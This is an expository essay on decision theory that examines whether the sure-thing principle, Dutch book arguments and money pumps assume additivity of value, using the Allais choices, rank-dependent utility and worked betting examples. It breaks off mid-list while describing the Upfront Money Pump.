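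With only a few states, P4 can hold despite a mismatch of this kind. If the scores for illness were 0, 6 and 9, he would bet on illness at both stakes, although the two functions would still have different shapes. Savage's theorem handles such cases with a structural condition that events can be divided as finely as one likes. Suppose a coin toss splits serious illness into two halves, each with scores of 0, 3 and 4.5. At the lower stakes the man would rather bet on one of these halves than on health, by 3 to 2. At the higher stakes he would rather bet on health, because another $10,000 adds 2 there and only 1.5 in the half.

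Wakker's tradeoff consistency condition relies on rich outcomes instead of finely divisible events. Wakker (2026), in *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions*, explains it as a way of comparing improvements. Suppose that, in the healthy state, getting $10,000 instead of nothing exactly makes up for a certain loss in the state of mild illness, and that getting $20,000 instead of $10,000 exactly makes up for the same loss. The two improvements are then equally good by this measure. Tradeoff consistency requires every other such measurement to agree, including those in other states. For an expected utility maximizer they do agree, because the two improvements must raise u by the same amount and the probability of the state cancels out. The man's measurements disagree, because in serious illness one improvement is worth six times the other to him.

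Tradeoff consistency combines two kinds of independence. The value of an improvement must not depend on what the agent gets in other states, or on the state in which the improvement occurs. Wakker notes that requiring consistency only within each state, which drops the second requirement, is often equivalent to having an additive representation. With the full condition, Köbberling and Wakker (2003) obtain expected utility in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*. They prove that, given solvability, preferences over acts with finitely many states fit expected utility exactly when they are a weak order and satisfy monotonicity, the Archimedean condition and tradeoff consistency. If at least two states matter, the probabilities are unique. Solvability is the only condition in the theorem that an expected utility maximizer can violate.

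### When there are only two states

The sure-thing principle is much weaker when there are only two states. Two acts that agree in one state can differ only in the other, so the principle requires only that the agent's ranking of outcomes in one state not depend on the outcome in the other. Suppose a cautious bettor ranks bets that pay x on heads and y on tails by x + y + min(x, y), the formula the shoe dealer used for left and right shoes. He prefers more money to less in either state, so he satisfies the sure-thing principle. No sum represents his ranking, for the same reason that none represents the dealer's.

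His preferences do violate tradeoff consistency. For him, raising the heads prize from $0 to $1 exactly makes up for lowering the tails prize from $1 to $0, and so does raising the heads prize from $1 to $3. Tradeoff consistency therefore requires the two increases to be equally good. But when the tails prize falls from $4 to $2, the first increase exactly makes up for the loss (both bets score 4), while the second more than makes up for it (the score rises from 6 to 7). *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) uses a theorem that tradeoff consistency implies expected utility, even with two states, if the preferences are a continuous and monotonic weak order.

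### The same axiom for lotteries

For lotteries, the agent's preferences depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, which makes a common utility function much easier to obtain. Fishburn and Wakker assume that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that produce the same lottery, and that some act produces each possible lottery. They show that, with the usual ordering and continuity conditions, the sure-thing principle is then equivalent to VNM independence.

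To see how the functions become equal, divide the states into n equally likely events. One act pays x in the first event and nothing otherwise, and another pays x in the second event and nothing otherwise. They produce the same lottery, so the agent is indifferent between them. Cancelling the terms for the other events gives

V₁(x) + V₂(0) = V₁(0) + V₂(x)

so V₁(x) − V₁(0) = V₂(x) − V₂(0). The two functions differ only by a constant, and the same goes for any other pair. A single function can therefore serve for all the events, each with weight 1/n. An outcome with probability 3/n simply fills three of them, and continuity takes care of probabilities that are not fractions.

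Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a version of the independence axiom without stating it. They formed mixtures of "utilities", by which they meant classes of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent. Such a mixture is well defined only if it makes no difference which lottery one picks from each class, which is the independence assumption. Norman Dalkey pointed this out in 1949 and Edmond Malinvaud in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker compare the step to adding masses, which is well defined because replacing one object by another of equal mass leaves the combined mass unchanged. Experiments have established this for masses, but a good deal of evidence counts against the corresponding assumption for preferences.

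Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book does contain an argument for the axiom. The outcomes of a lottery exclude each other, so one can't add to the value of another the way a right shoe adds to the value of a left one. The economist Paul Samuelson, who had doubted the axiom, wrote that "much brooding" over the words "mutually-exclusive" had convinced him in 1950. The argument rules out interactions like the one between the shoes, but an agent that will get only one outcome might still care how the possible outcomes are spread over the states, and in particular whether it could end up with nothing.

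### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais presented his examples at a conference in Paris in 1952. In one of them, a lottery has 100 tickets and the options pay as follows:

| Option | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% seem about the same and $5m is a lot more than $1m. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects had both preferences.

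No utility function fits both. If expected utility ranks A above B, then

u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0)

and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0). If it ranks D above C, then

0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0)

and subtracting 0.89·u($0) gives the opposite inequality.

A separate utility function for each group of tickets doesn't help either. A and B pay the same on the 89 tickets, and so do C and D, so in any sum over the three groups the term for those tickets cancels from both comparisons. Both then reduce to $1m on all 11 of the other tickets against $5m on ten of them and nothing on one. The Allais choices therefore conflict with additivity across states, not just with a common utility function.

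One way to avoid the contradiction is to describe the outcomes more finely. Somebody who draws the losing ticket after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than somebody who draws it in D. If the agent cares about this difference, it is part of the outcome under Gustafsson's definition, so B and D no longer give the same outcome on that ticket. However, the axiom rules out less as we redescribe outcomes more freely.

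Savage himself had chosen as most people do when Allais questioned him in Paris. On reflection he decided this was a mistake, comparable to an inconsistency in his beliefs, and changed his preferences. Allais saw no mistake, because he thought rationality required only a weak order and a preference for better chances of better outcomes. Whether people with the common preferences can be exploited is a separate question, which depends on how they make a series of choices.

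### Rank-dependent utility

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, allows the Allais choices while keeping much of the structure of expected utility. List the outcomes of an act from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the act is

u(x₁) + w(q₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(qₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

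where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome, which it is sure to reach, and adds each further step in utility, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that far. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility.

Let the utilities of $0, $1m and $5m be 0, 1 and 1.5, and let w(p) = p², which makes the agent cautious. The four options then come to:

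- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9801 + 0.005 = 0.985, to three places
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

The agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C. With the same utilities, expected utility would give 1 for A, 1.04 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.15 for D, so the weighting has reversed only the first choice. Raising the chance of at least $1m from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, whereas raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021. The single losing ticket in B reduces the gamble's value by over nine times as much as a ticket that lowered the chance from 11% to 10%.

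In rank-dependent utility, a state's weight depends on the outcomes in other states, but only through their order. Acts are comonotonic if they rank the states in the same order from best outcome to worst, with ties allowed. Within a set of comonotonic acts, each state's weight is fixed, so rank-dependent utility is an ordinary sum over states. It therefore satisfies the comonotonic sure-thing principle, which restricts the sure-thing principle to cases where all the acts are comonotonic.

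Suppose the 89 tickets pay $5m in A and B instead of $1m. Raising this to $10m leaves those tickets at the top in both, so the agent's preference between the two options can't change. But in the Allais choices, the common outcome falls from $1m to nothing. The 89 tickets pay more than the single ticket in B but less in C. The acts are not comonotonic, so the restricted principle does not apply.

In *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, Wakker (1996) proves that this restriction is the only difference between rank-dependent utility and expected utility. If at least three events matter and the utilities of the outcomes cover an interval, an agent that maximizes rank-dependent utility maximizes expected utility exactly when it satisfies the full sure-thing principle. Under the full principle, a single sum V₁ + … + Vₙ represents the agent's preferences over all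 acts. Among acts that rank the states in the same order, rank-dependent utility is also a sum, whose terms are fixed weights times u. Since additive representations are nearly unique, each Vⱼ must equal the corresponding weight times u, up to a constant. But Vⱼ is the same for every order of the states, so the weights can't depend on the order, and they behave as probabilities.

The uniqueness step needs care because acts that share an order don't include every combination of outcomes. *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets* (Wakker, 1993) describes another set of options with missing combinations, where an ordering satisfies the usual conditions but has no additive representation. On sets with a fixed order, those conditions do guarantee an additive representation, except possibly at the best and worst options.

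Wakker's result also requires rich outcomes. He describes an agent that bets on five states for a single prize, maximizes rank-dependent utility and satisfies the full sure-thing principle. It prefers to bet on state 4 rather than on 1 or 3, on 2 or 3 rather than on 1 or 4, on 1 or 5 rather than on 3 or 4, and on 1, 3 or 4 rather than on 2 or 5. Each state appears as often in the preferred bets as in the rejected ones, so no probabilities can make every preferred bet more likely to win than the one rejected for it. The sure-thing principle doesn't rule out these preferences for the same reason that coordinate independence didn't rule out the problem in the four-by-four table.

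The comonotonic sure-thing principle alone does not give rank-dependent utility, just as the full principle alone does not give expected utility. Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, find that it leads to a more general form, in which the weight of an event and the utility of an outcome need not separate. Tradeoff consistency separates them in both cases. With rich outcomes and at least three states that matter, the results line up like this:

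| Condition | Applied to all acts | Applied only to comonotonic acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sure-thing principle | A sum with one function per state | A sum of this kind for each order of the states |
| Tradeoff consistency | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |

The cautious bettor fits in the last cell. If utility equals money and w(½) = ⅓, a coin bet is worth two thirds of the smaller payment plus one third of the larger one. This equals one third of x + y + min(x, y), so he ranks bets by their rank-dependent utility.

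Since w is increasing, a rank-dependent agent never prefers an act that gives a worse outcome in every state. The Allais preferences therefore can't be rejected for leading to dominated acts in that sense. Baccelli and Hartmann show that the sure-thing principle is equivalent to a different dominance condition, which compares acts one event at a time before the uncertainty is fully resolved. C and D pay the same on the 89 tickets. On the other 11, the agent prefers what C pays, at least when the 89 tickets pay $1m, because it prefers A to B. The condition then requires it to prefer C to D. An agent that cares about how outcomes are spread can reply that its preference on the 11 tickets depended on the other 89 paying $1m, but the sure-thing principle forbids that dependence.

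Rank-dependent utility has a mixed record as a description of how people choose. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994) tested the restricted principle on a more general set of choices than the classic examples in *Comonotonic Independence*. Contrary to their expectations, it did no better than full independence. That counts against the theory as psychology, but not against its consistency. The point here requires only that an agent could rank all acts by rank-dependent utility without having an expected utility function.

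### The parts of an outcome

Expected utility does not require comparable additivity across the parts of an outcome, such as different goods or what happens at different times. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow u to combine these parts in any way. For u to be a sum over the parts, the agent must also satisfy a condition now usually called additive independence, which Peter Fishburn gave in 1965 in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. This condition requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each part of the outcome has the same probabilities in both, even if the parts are combined differently.

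For outcomes with two parts, the condition makes an even chance of (x, y) or (a, b) exactly as good as an even chance of (x, b) or (a, y). In terms of expected utility,

u(x, y) + u(a, b) = u(x, b) + u(a, y).

Now keep a and b fixed and rearrange:

u(x, y) = u(x, b) + [u(a, y) − u(a, b)].

The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so u is a sum of one function per part. Fishburn's proof covers any number of parts, although it requires every combination of them to be possible. It doesn't need solvability or continuity in the parts, because the agent's preferences over lotteries already provide a utility scale that measures differences between outcomes.

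The agent that wants shoes only in pairs maximizes expected utility but violates additive independence. It values an even chance of a pair or nothing at 5, and an even chance of a left shoe or a right shoe at 0. Additive independence would make these lotteries equally good, because both give a 50% chance of a left shoe and a 50% chance of a right shoe.

Additive independence is also stronger than the requirement that a sum represent the agent's ranking of sure outcomes. Suppose u(x, y) = xy for positive quantities of two goods. As we saw, log x + log y gives the same ranking of sure outcomes. But an even chance of (3, 3) or (1, 1) has an expected utility of 5, and an even chance of (3, 1) or (1, 3) has one of 3, so the agent prefers the first lottery even though both give each good an even chance of being 3 or 1. An agent whose utility is log x + log y would be indifferent between them, because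 taking logarithms preserves the order of the products but not the differences between them.

The parts can be winnings from separate bets, in which case ordinary risk aversion is enough to break the condition. Suppose an agent with no other money has a utility equal to the square root of its wealth, and holds two tickets that each pay $100 on the same flip of a fair coin. Each ticket alone has an expected utility of 5. If both pay on heads, together they have an expected utility of ½·√200, or about 7.1. If one pays on heads and the other on tails, the agent is sure to get $100, which has a utility of 10. Adding the tickets' expected utilities gives the right answer only in the second case, because the tickets never pay in the same state and the sum over tickets is therefore a sum over states.

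## Do Dutch books assume that the values of bets add up?

If two tickets never pay out in the same state, their expected utilities add up. Their prices may not, because an agent pays for a ticket in every state, including those where the ticket loses. This matters for the classic Dutch book argument, which measures degrees of belief by prices. An agent believes something to degree 0.3 if it regards 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the thing is true. The conclusion is that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. No degree of belief should be negative, a proposition that is bound to be true should get 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the degree of belief that one or the other is true should be the sum of the separate degrees.

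The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), imagines a bookie who deals in tickets on a horse race. He values a ticket that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins at one ounce, and a ticket that pays a pound if Molly wins at one ounce too. But he values a ticket that pays a pound if either of them wins at four ounces, and he will buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices. A customer buys one ticket on each horse and sells him an either-horse ticket. The bookie takes in two ounces and hands over four, and the race then goes as follows:

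| Winner | Bookie pays out | Bookie collects | Net, including prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewball | 1 pound | 1 pound | −2 ounces |
| Molly | 1 pound | 1 pound | −2 ounces |
| Another horse | nothing | nothing | −2 ounces |

If he had valued the either-horse ticket at less than two ounces, the customer could have made the same trades in reverse.

The other two laws need only one ticket each. Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments* that an agent that puts a negative price on a ticket will pay someone to take it, and an agent that prices a sure dollar at 90 cents will sell it for that. Only the law about sums requires several bets at once. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that nobody can make a book against prices that obey all three laws. Without this theorem, the argument would give no reason to obey the laws, since agents that obeyed them might also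 face a sure loss.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, splits the argument for the law about sums into two equalities. With V for the value of a ticket, they are

V(Stewball) + V(Molly) = V(both tickets together) = V(either-horse ticket).

The second equality is hard to deny. Whoever wins, the two single tickets together pay the same as the either-horse ticket, so an agent that valued them differently would be giving the same payoffs two different values. The first equality is value additivity, which Hájek calls the package principle. Nothing in the table supports it. The bookie could value each single ticket at one ounce, the pair at four, and the either-horse ticket also at four. He would then refuse the three trades if they were offered as a package, because he would see that he was giving away two ounces.

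### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based a theory of probability on bets of this kind in the 1930s. The lecture notes *De Finetti and the Dutch books* restate his result as a theorem about preferences. An act x pays x₁ dollars in the first state, x₂ in the second and so on, with losses as negative amounts, and x + z pays the sum of x and z in each state. The conditions are:

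1. Weak order.
2. Continuity: a small enough change in payments never reverses a strict preference.
3. Monotonicity: the agent prefers x to y if x pays more in every state.
4. Additivity: the agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when it ranks x + z at least as high as y + z, whatever z is.

(The notes have a weaker monotonicity condition, which an agent that is indifferent between all acts would also satisfy, so the theorem needs this stricter one.) Preferences satisfy the four conditions exactly when there are probabilities p₁, …, pₙ such that the agent ranks acts by

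p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

This is expected monetary value, and the probabilities are unique.

To see why, let c(x) be the sure amount exactly as good as x. Continuity and monotonicity guarantee that there is one. Since x ties with c(x), adding y to both sides shows that x + y ties with c(x) + y. Since y ties with c(y), adding c(x) to both sides shows that c(x) + y ties with c(x) + c(y). Therefore c(x + y) = c(x) + c(y).

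Let pⱼ be the sure amount that is as good as a ticket paying $1 in state j. Two such tickets are worth 2pⱼ and half a ticket is worth pⱼ/2, and continuity extends this to the amounts in between. Every act is a bundle of tickets on single states, so its value is the sum in the formula. A bundle with one ticket on each state pays a sure dollar, so the pⱼ sum to 1. The notes instead prove the theorem geometrically, by showing that the acts at least as good as nothing and the acts worse than nothing form two convex sets, and deriving the probabilities from the plane that separates them.

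The notes define a Dutch book as a list of swaps, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with less money in every state. Suppose an agent violates additivity because it ranks x at least as high as y but prefers y + z to x + z. It will swap y for x, and it will pay a small fee to swap x + z for y + z. Over the two swaps it gives up x, y and z and gets them all back, so it loses the fee in every state. Any violation of additivity therefore produces a Dutch book, given the other conditions. But the definition adds the swaps together without requiring that the agent would accept both at once. The no-book condition contains the same sum as the additivity condition, so it can't independently support additivity.

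Additivity is also much stronger than the sure-thing principle, which only lets us change what two acts pay in states where they pay the same amount. Let bet h pay $100 on heads and bet t pay $100 on tails, and suppose the agent is indifferent between them because the coin is fair. By additivity, adding h to both sides preserves the indifference, so 2h is as good as h + t. This means a coin flip for $200 or nothing is as good as a sure $100, but an agent even slightly averse to risk would prefer the sure $100. Accordingly, Wakker's *Prospect Theory* uses the no-book condition as a foundation for subjective probabilities and expected value, not expected utility. An argument for expected utility cannot use de Finetti's premise, because it rules out every utility function that is not linear in money.

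### Sensible beliefs and strange prices

Take an agent that has $100, maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth and knows that a coin is fair. How much will it pay for a ticket that returns $100 on heads? At a price of b, it ends up with 200 − b on heads and 100 − b on tails. The highest acceptable price makes this exactly as good as keeping the $100:

½ log(200 − b) + ½ log(100 − b) = log 100

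so (200 − b)(100 − b) = 10,000, and b is about $38.20. The price for the same ticket on tails is also $38.20. Yet the two tickets together return $100 whatever happens, so the agent values the pair at $100.

The agent's beliefs are coherent, since it gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each. But if its prices are read as degrees of belief, they are 0.382 each and sum to 0.764, although one of the two outcomes is certain. The prices are low because each ticket is risky on its own. Together the tickets carry no risk, because one of them is sure to pay. Once the agent has bought the heads ticket for $38.20, it will pay up to $61.80 for the tails ticket, and the two prices add up to $100.

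This agent won't sell a bookmaker both tickets at $38.20 each, which would guarantee the bookmaker a $100 payout. When it holds no ticket, it charges at least $61.80 for a promise to pay $100 on heads. The standard argument rules out this price difference by assuming that the agent will take either side of a bet at the same price. That assumption is another case of value additivity, because it makes the value of holding a ticket and the value of owing one cancel out. Armendt avoids defining fair odds this way for that reason.

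One can still construct a book by adding up offers that the agent would accept in different situations. If the agent had $100 and only the heads ticket, it would sell the ticket for $42, because it values a coin flip between $200 and $100 at √(200 × 100), or about $141.42. It would also sell the tails ticket for $42 if that were its only ticket. A trader who bought both tickets at these prices would pay $84 for a sure $100. But an agent that owns both tickets has a sure $200. It will not sell the first for less than $56.16 or, after that, the second for less than $43.84, and these prices add up to $100.

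### Schick's objection

The philosopher Frederic Schick made the general objection in a 1986 paper that attacked money pumps on the same ground. As Armendt sets it out, an agent has a value for a bet on p, a value for a bet on q and a value for the two bets together. When somebody offers it a Dutch book, it evaluates the bets together, sees that they lose money overall and turns them down. It also gives the pair the same value as a single bet on "p or q". So it avoids the loss and doesn't give the same thing two different values, even though its value for the pair isn't the sum of its values for the separate bets.

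A defender of Dutch books could assume only that bets which are acceptable separately are acceptable together. This weaker premise involves no sums, and it is all the bookmaker needs. But Schick's objection applies to it too, since things that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

In an example of Armendt's, you have $2. The bus home costs $1, but you would rather take a cab, which costs $6. You are willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a die comes up 6, and you would accept the same bet on a 5. You won't take both bets, because if you lose both you have to walk. Suppose walking has a utility of 0, the bus 10 and the cab 15. With no bet, you take the bus and get 10. With one bet, you have a one in six chance of the cab and can otherwise still afford the bus, so your expected utility is 10.83. With both bets, you have a one in three chance of the cab and otherwise walk, so your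 expected utility is 5. You maximize expected utility and have the right probabilities for a die, but you violate even the weaker premise.

Hájek describes a kind of interference between bets that doesn't depend on the prizes. A man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics. Betting on Labour therefore makes him less confident of winning a bet on her mood. Restricting the Dutch book argument to bets that don't interfere with each other would avoid this problem, but the argument then wouldn't apply to agents whose beliefs are incoherent only about matters where bets do interfere, and there may be such agents.

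With infinitely many bets, the premise fails even for simple preferences. Hájek takes an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants to eat as many as she can, but he will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece is better for her than leaving it, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. This affects the Dutch book argument for countable additivity, which extends the law about sums to infinitely many propositions.

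### One option valued in two ways

Frank Ramsey introduced the Dutch book in 1926 but mentioned it only in passing. He objected that if people broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. Skyrms and Armendt take this to be the real argument. In their view, the sure loss is only a vivid illustration of an inconsistency, so it doesn't matter that cunning bettors are rare or that one can always decline to bet. Armendt calls this inconsistency a divided mind, one that gives the same thing two values at the same time.

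This is a good defence of the second equality, but Schick questions the first. His agent assigns the same value to the pair of tickets whether you describe it as two bets or as a single bet on "either horse". Hájek likewise points out that people who reject the package principle can deny that they are guilty of any double-think.

Skyrms also argues for the first equality. If a bookie sells you one bet for an ounce of gold and another for two ounces, he has in effect sold you the combination for three. This is true if the bookie posts prices and has to honour them in any quantity. Skyrms also assumes at this stage that an ounce of gold is worth as much to the bookie after big winnings as after big losses, and for such a bookie the values should add. An agent for whom the values don't add has a good reason not to post prices. Skyrms warns that the best odds to post may be far from one's degrees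 of belief.

### Does it help to keep the stakes small?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti and others wanted to limit the stakes so that money would be a fair measure of value. This works quite well for the agent with logarithmic utility. It will pay $4.88 for a ticket that returns $10 on heads, and 49.9 cents for one that returns $1. At a $1 stake, its prices for heads and tails together fall short of a dollar by only a quarter of a cent. However, Ramsey had already observed that people may not bother with very small bets, so making such a bet has a negative value apart from its payoff.

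Prices for small bets also fail to reveal an agent's beliefs if its wealth already depends on the coin. Suppose it will have $200 if the coin lands heads and $50 if it lands tails. A dollar is worth four times as much to it on tails, so it will pay 20 cents per dollar for a small ticket on heads and 80 cents per dollar for one on tails. These prices add up to a dollar, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them at small stakes. But anyone who read them as beliefs would conclude that the agent thinks heads has a probability of 20%.

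Armendt's own defence starts from the idea that our beliefs do not depend on the stakes. People who doubt value additivity usually do so because losing two bets is worse for them than the sum of losing each. But doubling the stake on one bet should trouble them for the same reason, so they should already have objected to assigning each belief a fixed betting ratio. Armendt concludes that they are rejecting the whole practice of representing beliefs by bets and have not found a fallacy in the Dutch book.

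But a belief can stay the same at all stakes while the betting ratio changes. The agent with $100 believes in heads to degree ½ at both stakes, but pays 49.9% of a $1 stake and 38.2% of a $100 stake. A fixed ratio follows from a fixed belief only if value is proportional to the payoff. As Armendt points out in a footnote, a fixed ratio is equivalent to additivity for bets at different stakes on the same proposition, so his defence supports one additivity assumption with another.

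Even so, Armendt acknowledges that it doesn't cover every case. It addresses agents that value a combination of bets at less than the sum of its parts, but not agents that value the combination at more, such as someone who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that cover the same risks. Armendt thinks such cases are harder to find, and that the Dutch book still works as an illustration unless they are pervasive.

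The cautious bettor of the previous section, who gives the better payment of a coin bet a weight of only a third, is one of them. He will pay a third of the stake for a bet on heads, whether the stake is $1 or $1,000, and the same for a bet on tails. His betting ratio is therefore fixed, as Armendt's condition about stakes requires. But the two bets together are worth the full stake to him, so his prices don't add up. That may not matter if the argument is only an illustration, but it does if the argument is meant to show that every rational agent has additive prices.

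### Payoffs in utility

Skyrms's main reply is to state the bets' payoffs in utility. A sow and a boar may be worth more together than separately, but amounts of utility already include any such extra value, so it seems they must add.

He distinguishes two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate of two bets pays everything the two bets pay. The mathematical aggregate is a bet whose payoff in each state has a utility equal to the sum of the utilities of the two bets' payoffs in that state. He holds that the Dutch book needs additivity only for mathematical aggregates. On his view, failures of additivity for physical aggregates don't threaten the Dutch book, just as arithmetic isn't threatened by the fact that a quart of water and a quart of alcohol don't make two quarts.

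The agent with $100 and logarithmic utility is again an example, with the scale chosen so that doubling its wealth adds one unit. One bet gives it half a unit on heads and takes away half a unit on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. The payoffs of the two bets add up to zero in every state. Starting from $100, however, gaining half a unit means gaining $41.42, and losing half a unit means losing $29.29. An agent that made both bets would therefore gain $12.13 for certain, at the bookmaker's expense. When payoffs are in utility, their sum may not match what the agent would have after making all the trades, so a book in utility need not make the agent lose anything.

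Skyrms can accept this, because he never relied on the loss. He derives additivity from two premises about value. The first is that a bet with the same utility in every state is worth that utility. The second is that a mathematical aggregate of bets keeps its value if we replace the bets in it with others of equal value. Skyrms finds it hard to see how anyone could attack the second premise. But it has the same effect as de Finetti's additivity condition, with utilities in place of dollars, and the cautious bettor rejects it. For this bettor, one unit of utility on heads is worth the same as a third of a unit for certain, and so is one unit on tails. The second premise would make the two bets together worth two thirds of a unit, but together they guarantee a full unit. For doubters, Skyrms offers more restricted substitution principles from utility theory. These are related to the independence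 axioms, which the bettor also rejects.

The utilities are usually derived from a representation theorem, which already provides probabilities as well. Hájek observes that this threatens to make the Dutch book redundant. If the argument has to rely on the representation theorem, the question is whether that theorem proves additivity or assumes it.

Armendt concedes that it may be more the latter. Decision theorists choose their axioms with the expected utility formula in mind, and he quotes Richard Jeffrey's remark about one of his own: "The axiom is there because we need it". Someone who doubts that values add up can, for the same reason, doubt Jeffrey's axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle or the assumptions behind Ramsey's definition of degrees of belief. Armendt concludes that the two arguments support each other. The representation theorem shows that the theory is general, and the Dutch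 book makes it plausible that the probabilities in the theorem are somebody's beliefs.

Skyrms concludes instead that a serious critic of Dutch books must also question utility theory and the representation theorems. This is true of the cautious bettor, who objects to summing over states, but not of the bus passenger, who objects only to summing over bets and satisfies all of Savage's conditions on preference that bear on this choice. Moving to utilities answers the bus passenger's objection by giving up the sum over actual bets, but it answers the cautious bettor's only by assuming the sum over states.

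### Books without hedges

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch Books*, formulate de Finetti's principle without a bookmaker, as a condition on one agent's preferences at one time. This removes any question about what an opponent might do next or how the agent would respond. The definition in terms of a list of swaps is also static in this sense. It still involves adding up the swaps, but it makes it easy to specify which swaps one may add.

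An earlier version of *Comonotonic Book-Making with Nonadditive Probabilities* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2000) restricts the Dutch book principle to comonotonic acts, so the agent has to avoid a book only when all the gambles in it rank the states in the same order. This weaker requirement leads to rank-dependent utility, in which the decision weights of separate events need not add up to the weight of their union.

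The cautious bettor will swap a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 34 cents, and he will do the same with a ticket on tails. Together, the swaps give away a sure dollar for 68 cents. The restricted principle does not count this as a book, because heads is the better state for one ticket and tails is the better state for the other. If both tickets pay on heads, they are worth a third of a dollar each and two thirds together, so he loses nothing by selling both for 68 cents. As long as heads is the better state throughout, he gives it a fixed weight of a third and gives tails a fixed weight of two thirds. No swap that he accepts can then lower the weighted sum of his payoffs, so no list of swaps can leave him with less in both states.

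The restriction doesn't protect the agent with logarithmic utility while the payoffs are in money. If the agent has $100, a free ticket that pays $100 on heads is as good to it as a sure $41.42, but two such tickets on the same toss are only as good as a sure $73.21. It would therefore give up a sure $41 for either ticket, and it would give up the pair for $74. Together, the three swaps lose $8, and all the acts in them are comonotonic. The agent's prices fail to add up because its utility function is curved, whereas the cautious bettor's fail to add up only when one bet hedges another.

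Principi, Wakker and Wang (2025), in *Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms*, study the opposite restriction, to acts that vary in opposite directions and so hedge each other as much as possible. They find that de Finetti's principle is just as strong when it applies only to such acts, and still implies additive probabilities. Whether to accept the principle therefore depends on cases where one ticket insures the other, such as bets on heads and on tails.

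## Does the money pump against cycles assume that trades add up?

A Dutch book combines bets that an agent holds at the same time, whereas the trades in a money pump come one after another, and each replaces what the agent had before. The usual target is an agent with cyclic preferences, one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey.

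In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, a newly hired professor can have one of three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

He would give up $500 for one step in rank, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But he wouldn't give up $1,000 for two steps, so he prefers C to A. He starts with A. The dean offers him C in exchange for A and $20, then B for C and $20, and finally A for B and $20. He prefers each new contract to the one he holds by more than $20, so he accepts all three offers. He now has A again and is $60 poorer.

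Schick, whose objection to Dutch books we discussed in the previous section, argued that the money pump assumes additivity over time. Suppose the professor would pay up to $50 for each exchange on its own. If the values of the exchanges add up, the three are worth $150 to him and $60 is a bargain. But together they take him from A back to A, so the series is worth nothing to him. An agent that values the series as a whole can have cyclic preferences and still refuse to pay $60 for it.

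Schick is right about this pump. The professor may "get the drift" after two exchanges and stop, as Levy (2014) puts it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. If he knows all the offers in advance, as Gustafsson's fairness condition requires, he can also use backward induction, predicting his later choices and taking them into account in his earlier ones. To simplify, suppose that only the last exchange costs $20, and write A− for contract A with $20 less. Assume that he prefers A− to B, and C to A−.

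1. At the third offer he would have to choose between A− and B, and he would take A−.
2. At the second offer, accepting B would therefore lead to A−, while refusing would leave him with C. He would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting C means keeping it, and refusing means keeping A. He accepts.

He ends up with C and has paid nothing.

Foresight does not protect against every pump, however. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described one in which the dean repeats any offer that the professor refuses, up to three offers in all. If the professor refuses the first offer, he will accept the next two and end up with B. If he accepts it, he will accept the other two and end up with A−. He prefers A− to B, so he makes all three exchanges and pays. The weakness of this pump is that he has to predict what he would do after choices that are irrational by backward induction's own standard,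 and someone who has made one mistake may well make another.

### Paying once, at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by reversing the order of the offers. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The professor has A, and the dean will make up to three offers. The meeting ends as soon as the professor accepts one.

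1. Pay $20 and keep A, which gives him A−.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

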